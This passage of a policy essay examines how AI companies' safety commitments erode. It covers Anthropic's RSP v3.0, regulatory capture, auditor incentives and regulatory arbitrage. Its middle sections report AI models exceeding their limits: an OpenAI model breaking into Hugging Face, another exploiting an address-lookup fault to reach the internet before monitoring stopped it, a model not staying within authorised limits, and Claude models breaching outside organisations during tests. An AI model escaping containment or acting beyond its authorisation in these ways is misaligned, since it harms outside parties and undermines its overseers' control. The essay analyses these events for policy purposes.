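In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also explained how the old policy had disappointed it. It had expected that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet the tests did not prove that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, governments had turned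 towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher levels of protection, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

A further reason, which Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very costly protections or a pause. A strict promise can therefore weaken without any change to its text if the firm that must keep it also interprets the tests. Anthropic says it erred on the side of caution in uncertain cases, and it did activate stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. But by its own account those protections came at a reasonable cost, so the episode is little evidence of what it would have done if they had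 been very costly.

In May 2025, eight days before that activation, Anthropic also narrowed the stronger security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger came mainly from many people getting round a model's restrictions, which was more likely to happen through a trick that worked on the public product than through theft by an employee. This reason concerns risk and may well be correct, but the change made the requirement easier to meet just before it took effect.

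### Does version 3.0 count as erosion?

Williams and Freund, who also work at GovAI, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It still commits to maintaining those it activated in 2025, whatever its rivals do. The old policy was also conditional in principle, because of the clause about competitors. Anthropic used to start with a high standard that it could lower if rivals fell short, and now starts with a lower one that it will raise if they do well or if it has a clear lead.

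They see real gains in openness. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explaining why it is going ahead. A public roadmap sets out nonbinding safety goals. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

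Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model whose risk is unacceptable. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny, and keeping it would have signalled that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends deployment is unlikely to have either effect. Anthropic also sets its own goals and grades its own progress. It must submit a Risk Report to an outside reviewer only if the report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Williams and Freund think that a company that blames a collective-action problem should push harder for regulation. They still prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and they had already thought a pause unlikely.

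The written rule does less well on the four questions for telling erosion from justified revision. Anthropic now demands less of itself for future models. It cited the conduct of rivals, the ambiguity of tests and the political climate, none of which is evidence that the models are safer. The request came from the firm that the rule binds, and a duty to publish a report does not replace a duty to stop. Anthropic itself gave competition as part of the explanation, although it was responding to a situation it expected rather than to a particular rival's move. If Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic would not have paused anyway, the practical loss is smaller than the change in wording suggests.

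They also fear that other companies will copy the retreat without the added openness. Many companies' commitments were already weak. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They apparently scored Anthropic's earlier text, since they quote the clause about competitors that version 3.0 replaced. A company that combined the group's best practices would have scored 54%, so most of the firms could have promised far more than they did.

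These scores measure what companies put in writing, not what they do, and they involve judgment. They also do not clearly show that firms at the front of the race promise least. On governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored between 12% and 16%. G42, an Emirati company outside the leading group, scored 38%. Stelling and colleagues note that a firm further from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to keep them.

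xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their policies during the study, before Anthropic's version 3.0. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify the authorities. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", and removed a figure for how much AI would have to speed up AI research before it counted as dangerous. Anthropic explained its changes at length, but neither xAI nor Google DeepMind gave a clear justification, so outsiders could not easily tell whether each company had learned something or wanted more freedom to act.

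### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not fully determine how leading AI companies behave. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its best models while its rivals continued training theirs.

In July, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both events. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its actions. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August,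 according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The Astra finding is the better evidence that written policies can work. OpenAI had promised safeguards during development at the Critical level, and it delayed work on the model because of a test result, before the model had harmed anyone. But the result came within weeks of a real break-in, so nobody can tell whether it would have been enough alone. The break-in also exposed a weakness in policies that depend on a company's estimate of what its own models can do. OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped, so it was not monitoring it.

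OpenAI then made new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, which requires roughly 20% more computing. The dispute between Critch and Christiano lacked figures of this kind. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that adds this monitoring can do about 83% as much training as before. The loss stays at that level unless it compounds, which Critch would expect it to do.

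The second pause began after a model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access on 20 September. The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how the model contacted an outside chatbot and how OpenAI's monitoring caught it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed both on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

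OpenAI also cancelled a product launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, still gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards.

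Anthropic slowed down too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it disclosed that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had admitted that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but says it decided this independently of any safety incidents.

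These cases do not show one company matching another's pause, since Anthropic did not present its delay as a response to OpenAI's. OpenAI said that its pause weakened its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It therefore lacked the quick knowledge of rivals' conduct that favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI has since called for common standards so that more careful firms would not be at a disadvantage.

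The pauses are evidence that firms will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for safety, but they are weaker evidence of how large a disadvantage firms will accept. Most followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company or harmed outsiders, so the company also had private reasons to stop, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost trust. The pauses of known length lasted between 11 days and six weeks. In Gan's illustrative model, the pace that served all the laboratories' interests added more than four years to an 18-month race. A company that can withstand a delay of a few weeks may be unable to withstand one of several years.

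### Promises made since the incidents

Rivals' promises can also push standards up. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. They receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the needs of each assessment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a weaker commitment, the voluntary accord it had signed at the White House. Thezvi hopes the pilot will lead to the full access that Altman pledged.

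OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which no longer suited the systems it was building. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This documentation would be modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases.

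No published replacement for the framework had been found by early December. OpenAI's practice had therefore become stricter than its published text, but a company can abandon a practice more quietly than it can amend a policy. Where a company writes down a promise now matters too, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. This also gives developers a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets such laws. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for practices that go further than the law requires. If the rewritten Preparedness Framework keeps the April 2025 clause, OpenAI will still be able to lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker.

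## How do regulators and auditors come to favour those they check?

A developer can change its own safety policy alone, but it needs help to weaken a law. It has to persuade a legislature to demand less, an agency to enforce the law less strictly, or an auditor to report no problems. Persuading a legislature or agency takes political effort, but persuading an auditor may not, because a company that hires its own auditor can replace it the next year.

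### Why a few firms outweigh many citizens

Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost five firms $100 million each and give 100 million people protection worth $10 each. The rule is worth having, because its benefits total $1 billion and its costs total $500 million. Now suppose a $2 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating it by ten percentage points. That extra chance of saving $100 million is worth $10 million to each firm, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four contributed nothing. Each citizen has only $10 at stake, and one letter to a representative would barely change the odds, so each would do better to go to work than to take a day off to write one.

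In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. According to ProMarket (2021), he took from Mancur Olson, a theorist of collective action, the idea that a compact group of producers organises more easily than a scattered public. Stigler added that voters have little reason to study issues that each cost them a few dollars, so a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while the people he has protected hardly notice.

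Stigler was thinking mainly of rules that keep rivals out. He argued that an industry with political power prefers such rules to cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since it was created in 1938.

Stigler's statistical evidence only partly supported his thesis. As he expected, states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits on trucks where more farmers owned trucks and where trucks competed less with the railways. But when he tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, only nine of his 22 estimates across 11 occupations were statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase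 "regulatory capture", which readers now associate with the article, never appears in it.

The arithmetic also predicts too much. If concentrated interests always won, nobody would have cleaner air or insured bank deposits.

### Information, jobs and a shared outlook

An agency may favour an industry because it depends on that industry for facts. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) brings together several accounts of how this happens. American agencies must consider every submission they receive on a proposed rule, so firms can overwhelm them with technical material, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". An agency may also lack the staff to question what firms tell it. This can happen without any official being corrupt. An AI regulator would start from a weak position, because developers hold the unreleased models and most of the test results.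 OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and a regulator relying on OpenAI's estimate would have made the same mistake.

Officials also move between agencies and the firms they supervise. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists, according to a count that Kwak cites. Officials may go easy on a future employer, but Kwak focuses more on how these moves shape the way officials see the world, which he calls "cultural capture". He argues that regulators more readily accept a position from people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status, or people they know socially.

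Kwak takes his evidence from psychology. When experimenters sort strangers into groups on some trivial basis, people give more money to members of their own group and trust them more. Kwak also tells of a visit to a large bank in 2010 by the team setting up a new consumer-protection bureau. A bank executive mistook an employee of the agency that regulated the bank for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

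Few researchers have tried to measure this. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, surveyed supervisors at two Dutch financial authorities, whose staff had spent an average of 4.9 years in the financial sector. Supervisors who had worked in the sector longer identified more strongly with it. They were more likely, for example, to say "we" when talking about it. The correlation was weak, at 0.17, so years in finance accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how strongly they identified with it. Supervisors who identified more with finance also rated their own job performance lower, unless they also identified strongly with the supervisor's profession.

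Veltrop and de Haan read this as evidence that former bankers are more lenient. But they asked supervisors how their boss would rate their performance on things such as completing assigned duties, and did not examine any decision about a bank. They also surveyed supervisors only once, so the study cannot establish that careers in finance caused either result. If professional pride does protect supervisors, that would matter for AI, because an agency that refused to hire from the AI laboratories would struggle to find anyone who understood them.

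Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that he cannot prove his case from data. Any regulatory decision always has several explanations that would each be sufficient, and nobody records which regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

### What would count as proof?

After a disaster, people readily suspect capture when they learn that inspectors had socialised with the managers they inspected. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) compares this evidence to a quarrel between a murder victim and his son a few days before the murder. The quarrel gives detectives a reason to question the son, but it is not enough to convict him.

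They would ask anyone alleging capture to do the following:

1. State what the public interest requires, in terms that argument or evidence could overturn.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

Showing that a rule benefits an industry is not enough to show that the regulator favours it. After American textile firms had paid to meet a limit on cotton dust, the large ones stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American regulation could also explain why the firms stopped asking. In a much-quoted letter of 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not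 to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways, since it would come to see things the railways' way. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter is evidence only of what Olney predicted, not of what the commission did.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture "exceptionally demanding", because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss offer only one case that comes close to meeting it, the Civil Aeronautics Board, and consider even that proof incomplete. Capture is also hard to prove in the deregulation of American finance before the 2008 crisis. Kwak believes banks influenced their regulators, but he admits that officials had plausible arguments at the time that freer markets would make credit cheaper.

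A standard this high will miss some real capture. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false alarms are now much more common, and because people who believe an agency is captured tend to demand that it be abolished rather than repaired. Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose lobbyists dilute the safety rule described above until it costs $300 million and provides $400 million worth of protection. The public has lost most of its gain but is still better off with the rule than without it, which Carpenter and Moss call "weak capture". If the diluted rule provided only $200 million worth of protection, the public would be better off repealing it or starting again, and the capture would be "strong".

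Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two kinds of capture. In "entry-barrier capture", which Stigler studied, firms obtain rules that hurt their rivals. In "corrosive capture", firms weaken the rules that bind them or the enforcement of those rules. Carpenter and Moss think most recent complaints concern corrosive capture. They suggest it is also easier to organise, because lower costs can benefit every firm in an industry, whereas a barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

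### Auditors who need clients

Capture is hard to prove partly because nobody can observe what an uncaptured regulator would have decided. But researchers can sometimes check a paid inspector's result by measuring the same thing again.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, which plants reported as about 24,000 rupees on average. Most fees were less than an honest audit would have cost, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and risked losing their certificates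 for inaccurate reports.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For half of them, chosen at random, Duflo, her colleagues and the state's pollution regulator changed the arrangement. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit. They sent independent technicians, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

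Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully at the plants that could not choose or dismiss them. Plants under the new arrangement then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut most, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

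Because auditors were assigned at random, the experiment is strong evidence that their position made them dishonest and that changing it can protect the public. It can't show which of the four changes caused the effect, although Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped. The result also depended on a regulator willing to act on bad reports, and on a harm that a second technician could measure at the same chimney a few weeks later.

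The Gujarat reform removed competition for clients along with several other things, so it cannot isolate the effect of competition. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to isolating it. The study analysed 28,001,355 vehicle-emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Most of these facilities also repair cars, and a driver who gets an easy pass may bring in repair business for years. The state fixes the price of the test, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by being lenient. To pass a car that would otherwise fail, some mechanics adjust it temporarily or test a cleaner car in its place.

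A garage's pass rate rose with each additional competitor nearby, up to the sixth. New garages were the most lenient when they faced competition, while garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to it. Competition had a larger effect on the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which helps to rule out the explanation that busy areas simply have cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues infer cheating from patterns in the results, and they did not assign competitors at random or retest the cars, so their evidence that competition caused the leniency is weaker than the Gujarat evidence on auditors' incentives.

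Tightening a standard may not help much when inspectors want to keep their customers. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rule changed.

Credit-rating agencies have a similar problem, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings rose as Fitch grew into a serious third competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. According to Bennett and colleagues, who summarise the study, investors also received less accurate information. No law forbids a generous rating, so agencies could raise ratings without cheating. The study cannot rule out every other change in the bond market over the same years, and it does not separate the effect of a third competitor from the effect of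 issuers paying for ratings. Strobl and Xia, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

| | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | What can the client do about a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old arrangement | The plant | The plant | Hire another auditor |
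| Gujarat, new arrangement | A random draw | A central pool | Reduce pollution |
| New York emissions tests | The driver | The driver, at a price the state fixes | Try another garage |
| Credit ratings | Usually the issuer | Usually the issuer | Turn to another agency |

### Two fears about AI lobbying

People who warn of capture in AI policy often mean opposite things. Some fear that developers will keep rules weak or prevent them, while others fear that the largest developers will support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

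In an early interview study, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts how industry might influence American AI policy. The experts worried mainly about corrosion, meaning no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems policymakers consider), 13 advocacy such as lobbying, 10 influence over academic research, and 9 the control of information. These counts show which channels informed people found plausible, but not that any of these channels had changed a law, so they fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

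Since then, the industry has openly funded election campaigns, on more than one side. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These donations show that people in the industry are deliberately trying to shape policy, which is part of what Carpenter and Moss require. To show capture, someone would also have to identify a rule that changed as a result and explain why the public is worse off.

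The division matters for Stigler's arithmetic, which assumes that all five firms want the same thing. If one firm expects to gain from the safety rule because it already takes the precautions and its rivals do not, it has a reason to lobby for the rule, which the 100 million citizens also want but would never organise to lobby for themselves.

Its help also makes other people suspicious. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and of harming start-ups in the process. The complaint has a respectable basis in economics. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even useful safety rules can weaken competition. Large drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe more easily than small ones do, and many small American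 banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010. A duty that costs every AI developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a firm earning $10 billion, and 20% for one earning $50 million.

How far this applies depends on how a legislature writes the rule. Fixed costs, such as a legal team or a safety report, weigh more heavily on small firms, but the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring rises with the amount of training a firm does. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, as California has done with its fines. Large firms do not always prevail over small ones in politics, either. Stigler himself noted that when the American government allocated quotas for importing cheap oil in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily use and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

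The same test applies to OpenAI's call for common standards, which could raise safety, hamper newcomers, or both. OpenAI's interest in them is a reason to ask which companies would bear the cost and whether the required precautions reduce risk, but it does not answer either question.

### Who hires the AI auditor?

The studies of auditors are directly relevant to AI, because developers mostly choose who examines them. OpenAI selected its four outside evaluators, and Anthropic has to send a Risk Report to an outside reviewer only in limited circumstances. xAI dropped its promise of outside testing altogether.

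An evaluator that refuses fees removes one source of pressure but still depends on the developer for access to its models. If several groups can do the work, a developer can give more access to the one that causes less trouble, much as a driver goes back to the garage that passed his car. The New York and Gujarat evidence does not establish that AI evaluators go easy on developers to keep their access. There are few such evaluators, and their influence depends on a reputation for independence that a lenient report could destroy. But if they did soften their findings, outsiders would find it hard to tell unless a second team received the same access to the same model.

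The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for outside auditors. Because it is voluntary, a signatory that disliked its auditor's conclusions could leave without breaking any law. A statute can make audits mandatory, but that would not be enough if the developer still chose and paid the auditor. Licensing auditors or limiting how long they serve one client would help only if someone also checked their work, since Gujarat had both protections when 29% of readings were false.

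A law modelled on the Gujarat reform would stop AI developers from choosing their own auditors. Developers would pay into a common fund, a public body would assign auditors at random and set their fees, and a second team would repeat some of the tests without warning. The developer could correct errors of fact but could not end the contract because of the findings. Several of these steps are harder for AI than for factories. Only a handful of groups can test the most advanced models, so there would be few auditors to choose from, and many qualified people have worked for the developers or hope to. Repeating a test is also less informative when experts disagree about what it measures.

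The public body that assigned the auditors would itself become a target for lobbying. But a developer that wanted a gentler audit would have to influence that body, because it could no longer just switch auditors.

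## Do safety rules weaken when companies can move or threaten to?

A company may be able to change its regulator. Using that option is called jurisdictional arbitrage, and it takes three forms. A firm can relocate to a country or state with weaker rules. It can stay in the same country and switch to another regulator, as an American bank does when it swaps one kind of charter for another. It can also keep its current regulator and threaten to do either.

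Computing can move more easily than a factory. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at this loophole on 16 November 2026.

### When does leaving pay?

A firm gains by leaving if

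compliance cost saved > moving costs + profit lost from the market it leaves.

Suppose a testing law costs an AI developer $50 million a year and the firm plans five years ahead. Escaping the law would save it $250 million, and moving its laboratory abroad would cost $120 million. If the law applies only to laboratories inside the country, the firm can move without losing any profit from its domestic sales. It leaves because moving would save it $130 million overall.

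Now suppose the law applies to every model sold in the country, wherever it was built. Moving the laboratory would then save the firm nothing. It could avoid the law only by giving up its customers there, who bring in $400 million a year before compliance costs, or $2 billion over five years. The firm would withdraw only if those customers brought in less than $50 million a year. A large country can therefore keep a costly rule if it applies to sales, but a small country with such a rule may lose the product.

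Governments rarely know how likely a rule is to drive a firm out, and firms have a reason to exaggerate the risk. Suppose a government values a rule at $40 million a year and a firm's presence at $500 million a year. If it sees a 10% chance that the rule will drive the firm out, keeping the rule has an expected cost of $50 million a year, which is more than the rule is worth. The government gives way, even though there was a 90% chance that the firm would have stayed. Such threats are easy to make. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, and within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

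### Banks that choose their supervisor

American law requires state and federal supervisors to take turns examining the same state-chartered banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation to compare how the two apply identical rules. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered banks with assets below $10 billion from 1996 to 2010, which supervisors examined every 12 or 18 months. Because the turns follow the calendar, state supervisors cannot have seemed lenient merely because they examined healthier banks.

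Federal supervisors lowered banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors also raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. Under federal examiners, the same banks reported more bad loans and held more capital against losses. A 2012 version of this research also found more bank failures in states whose supervisors were more lenient than federal ones.

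That early version attributed some of the differences between states to capture by industry. A 2013 version found no support for corruption as an explanation, including supervisors' hope of a job in banking. It pointed instead to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. A supervisor who worries about local lending may go easy on a bank even if the bank has never threatened to leave. The study shows how much a bank could gain from a gentler supervisor. It doesn't show how often banks switch to get one, because no bank could choose who examined it next.

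Countrywide Financial, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised its bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. In December 2006 Countrywide applied to turn the bank into a savings institution, which would put both under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS got its funding from fees on the institutions it supervised, so a large newcomer would increase its income. In its 2011 report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cited a Countrywide briefing paper that described the OTS as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve in overseeing parent companies.

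The OTS approved the application in March 2007. By then Countrywide had made many of the loans that ruined it, so the switch explains little of its collapse. The switch is better evidence that firms compare regulators and that an agency may benefit from being the one they prefer. Congress abolished the OTS in its 2010 financial reforms.

### Ships that change flags

A ship is subject to the law of the country where its owner registers it, and the owner can register it almost anywhere. American owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s, and Liberia opened a rival register in 1948. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage, most of it for owners who live elsewhere. Switching to one of these "flags of convenience" costs little more than a registration fee, and the owner loses no business because the ship still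 calls at the same ports.

In March 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, under which they coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their harbours. Inspectors can check a ship under any flag against international safety conventions and detain it until the owner repairs the faults. The authorities publish each register's detention rate and inspect ships from the worst registers more often. An owner who uses a careless register can therefore have ships held in port for days. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have both made the list of registers with good records, so an open register can survive without being among the laxest.

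Port inspections only partly replace strict oversight by the country where a ship is registered. An inspector can see a cracked hull but not how many hours the crew slept last month. Some owners change a ship's flag before its last voyage so they can have it broken up cheaply on a beach, outside European recycling rules. Others, such as the operators of tankers that carry sanctioned oil, avoid ports with strict inspections altogether.

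### How common are regulatory races?

Shipping is an unusual case. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) reviewed research on labour law, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. They argue that a race requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments to shape their rules to attract or keep those firms. They found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

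Their review gives reason to doubt that strict countries must relax their rules or decline, as they must in version 1c of Critch's production web. It does not rule out a race to relax rules in AI, where software and computing may be easier to move than the factories in older studies. *The Race to the Middle*, an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that American states often converge on moderate rules. Companies ask for rules they already know, compatible systems become more useful as more states adopt them, and a state with mainstream rules is less likely to provoke federal intervention.

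Strict rules can also spread across borders. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Congress had let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them so they could sell cars there. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's. A manufacturer that already builds a cleaner car has less to lose from a stricter national rule, and may welcome one that burdens its rivals.

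In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes five conditions under which companies apply the European Union's rules worldwide. AI models that a developer runs on its own computers meet more of these conditions than open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are published for anyone to download.

| Bradford's condition | Model run by its developer | Open weights |
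|---|---|---|
| A large market | Met: the Union has about 450 million people | Weaker: the developer may earn nothing from downloads |
| The capacity to enforce | Mostly met: regulators can fine a developer a share of its worldwide revenue | Weak against anonymous copies |
| Strict rules | Partly met: some duties start late | Partly met: many open models have lighter duties |
| A target that cannot move | Met: European customers stay in Europe | Not met: copies can run anywhere |
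| One version for every market | Met for training, but not for filters and features | Met at release, until users modify the weights |

Training is too expensive to repeat for each country, so a rule on how developers test a model or secure its weights may change the model that everyone uses. But a notice to users or a ban on one feature can apply in Europe alone. A developer can also withhold the product there. In 2024 Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of its open Llama models excluded companies based in the European Union, which limited European firms' use of the models without changing the models.

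When a developer releases a model's weights openly, people can use the model in countries where the developer does no business. A penalty works only if the developer has assets or sales within regulators' reach, and it cannot recall copies already circulating. Regulators could still act against companies that offer services built on the weights, much as port inspectors act against a ship whose owner they cannot find.

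### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The Act applies to systems sold or used in the Union wherever the provider is based, so a firm cannot avoid these duties by moving its office.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most such systems, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, as the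 National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Supporters of the delay pointed out that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to comply, and that several governments had not appointed the authorities that would check compliance. A firm that built its testing programme before the standards were finished might have had to rebuild it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission presented simpler rules as a way to make Europe more competitive.

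Unfinished standards justify some delay, but they are not evidence that hiring software has become less risky. The delay removes 16 months of protection in the first group of cases and 12 in the second, without an equivalent replacement. This erodes the safeguard, though only temporarily if the new dates hold. Competition was one of several causes. Firms' ability to relocate cannot have been the main one, because the Act would still have applied to them after they moved.

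### Colorado rewrites a law before it starts

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a similar law on 17 May 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill* reports that Polis signed it "with reservations" because he worried about its effect on the industry.

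Four weeks later, Polis, the attorney general and the Senate majority leader promised to revise the law. Their letter (State of Colorado, 2024) reported businesses' fears of high costs, lost jobs and trouble raising capital. The three also worried that a separate law in each state would deter investment, and wanted the world to know that "Colorado is open for business". The letter is unusually direct evidence of the second condition in Carruthers and Lamoreaux's review, since a government was adjusting its rules with investment in mind.

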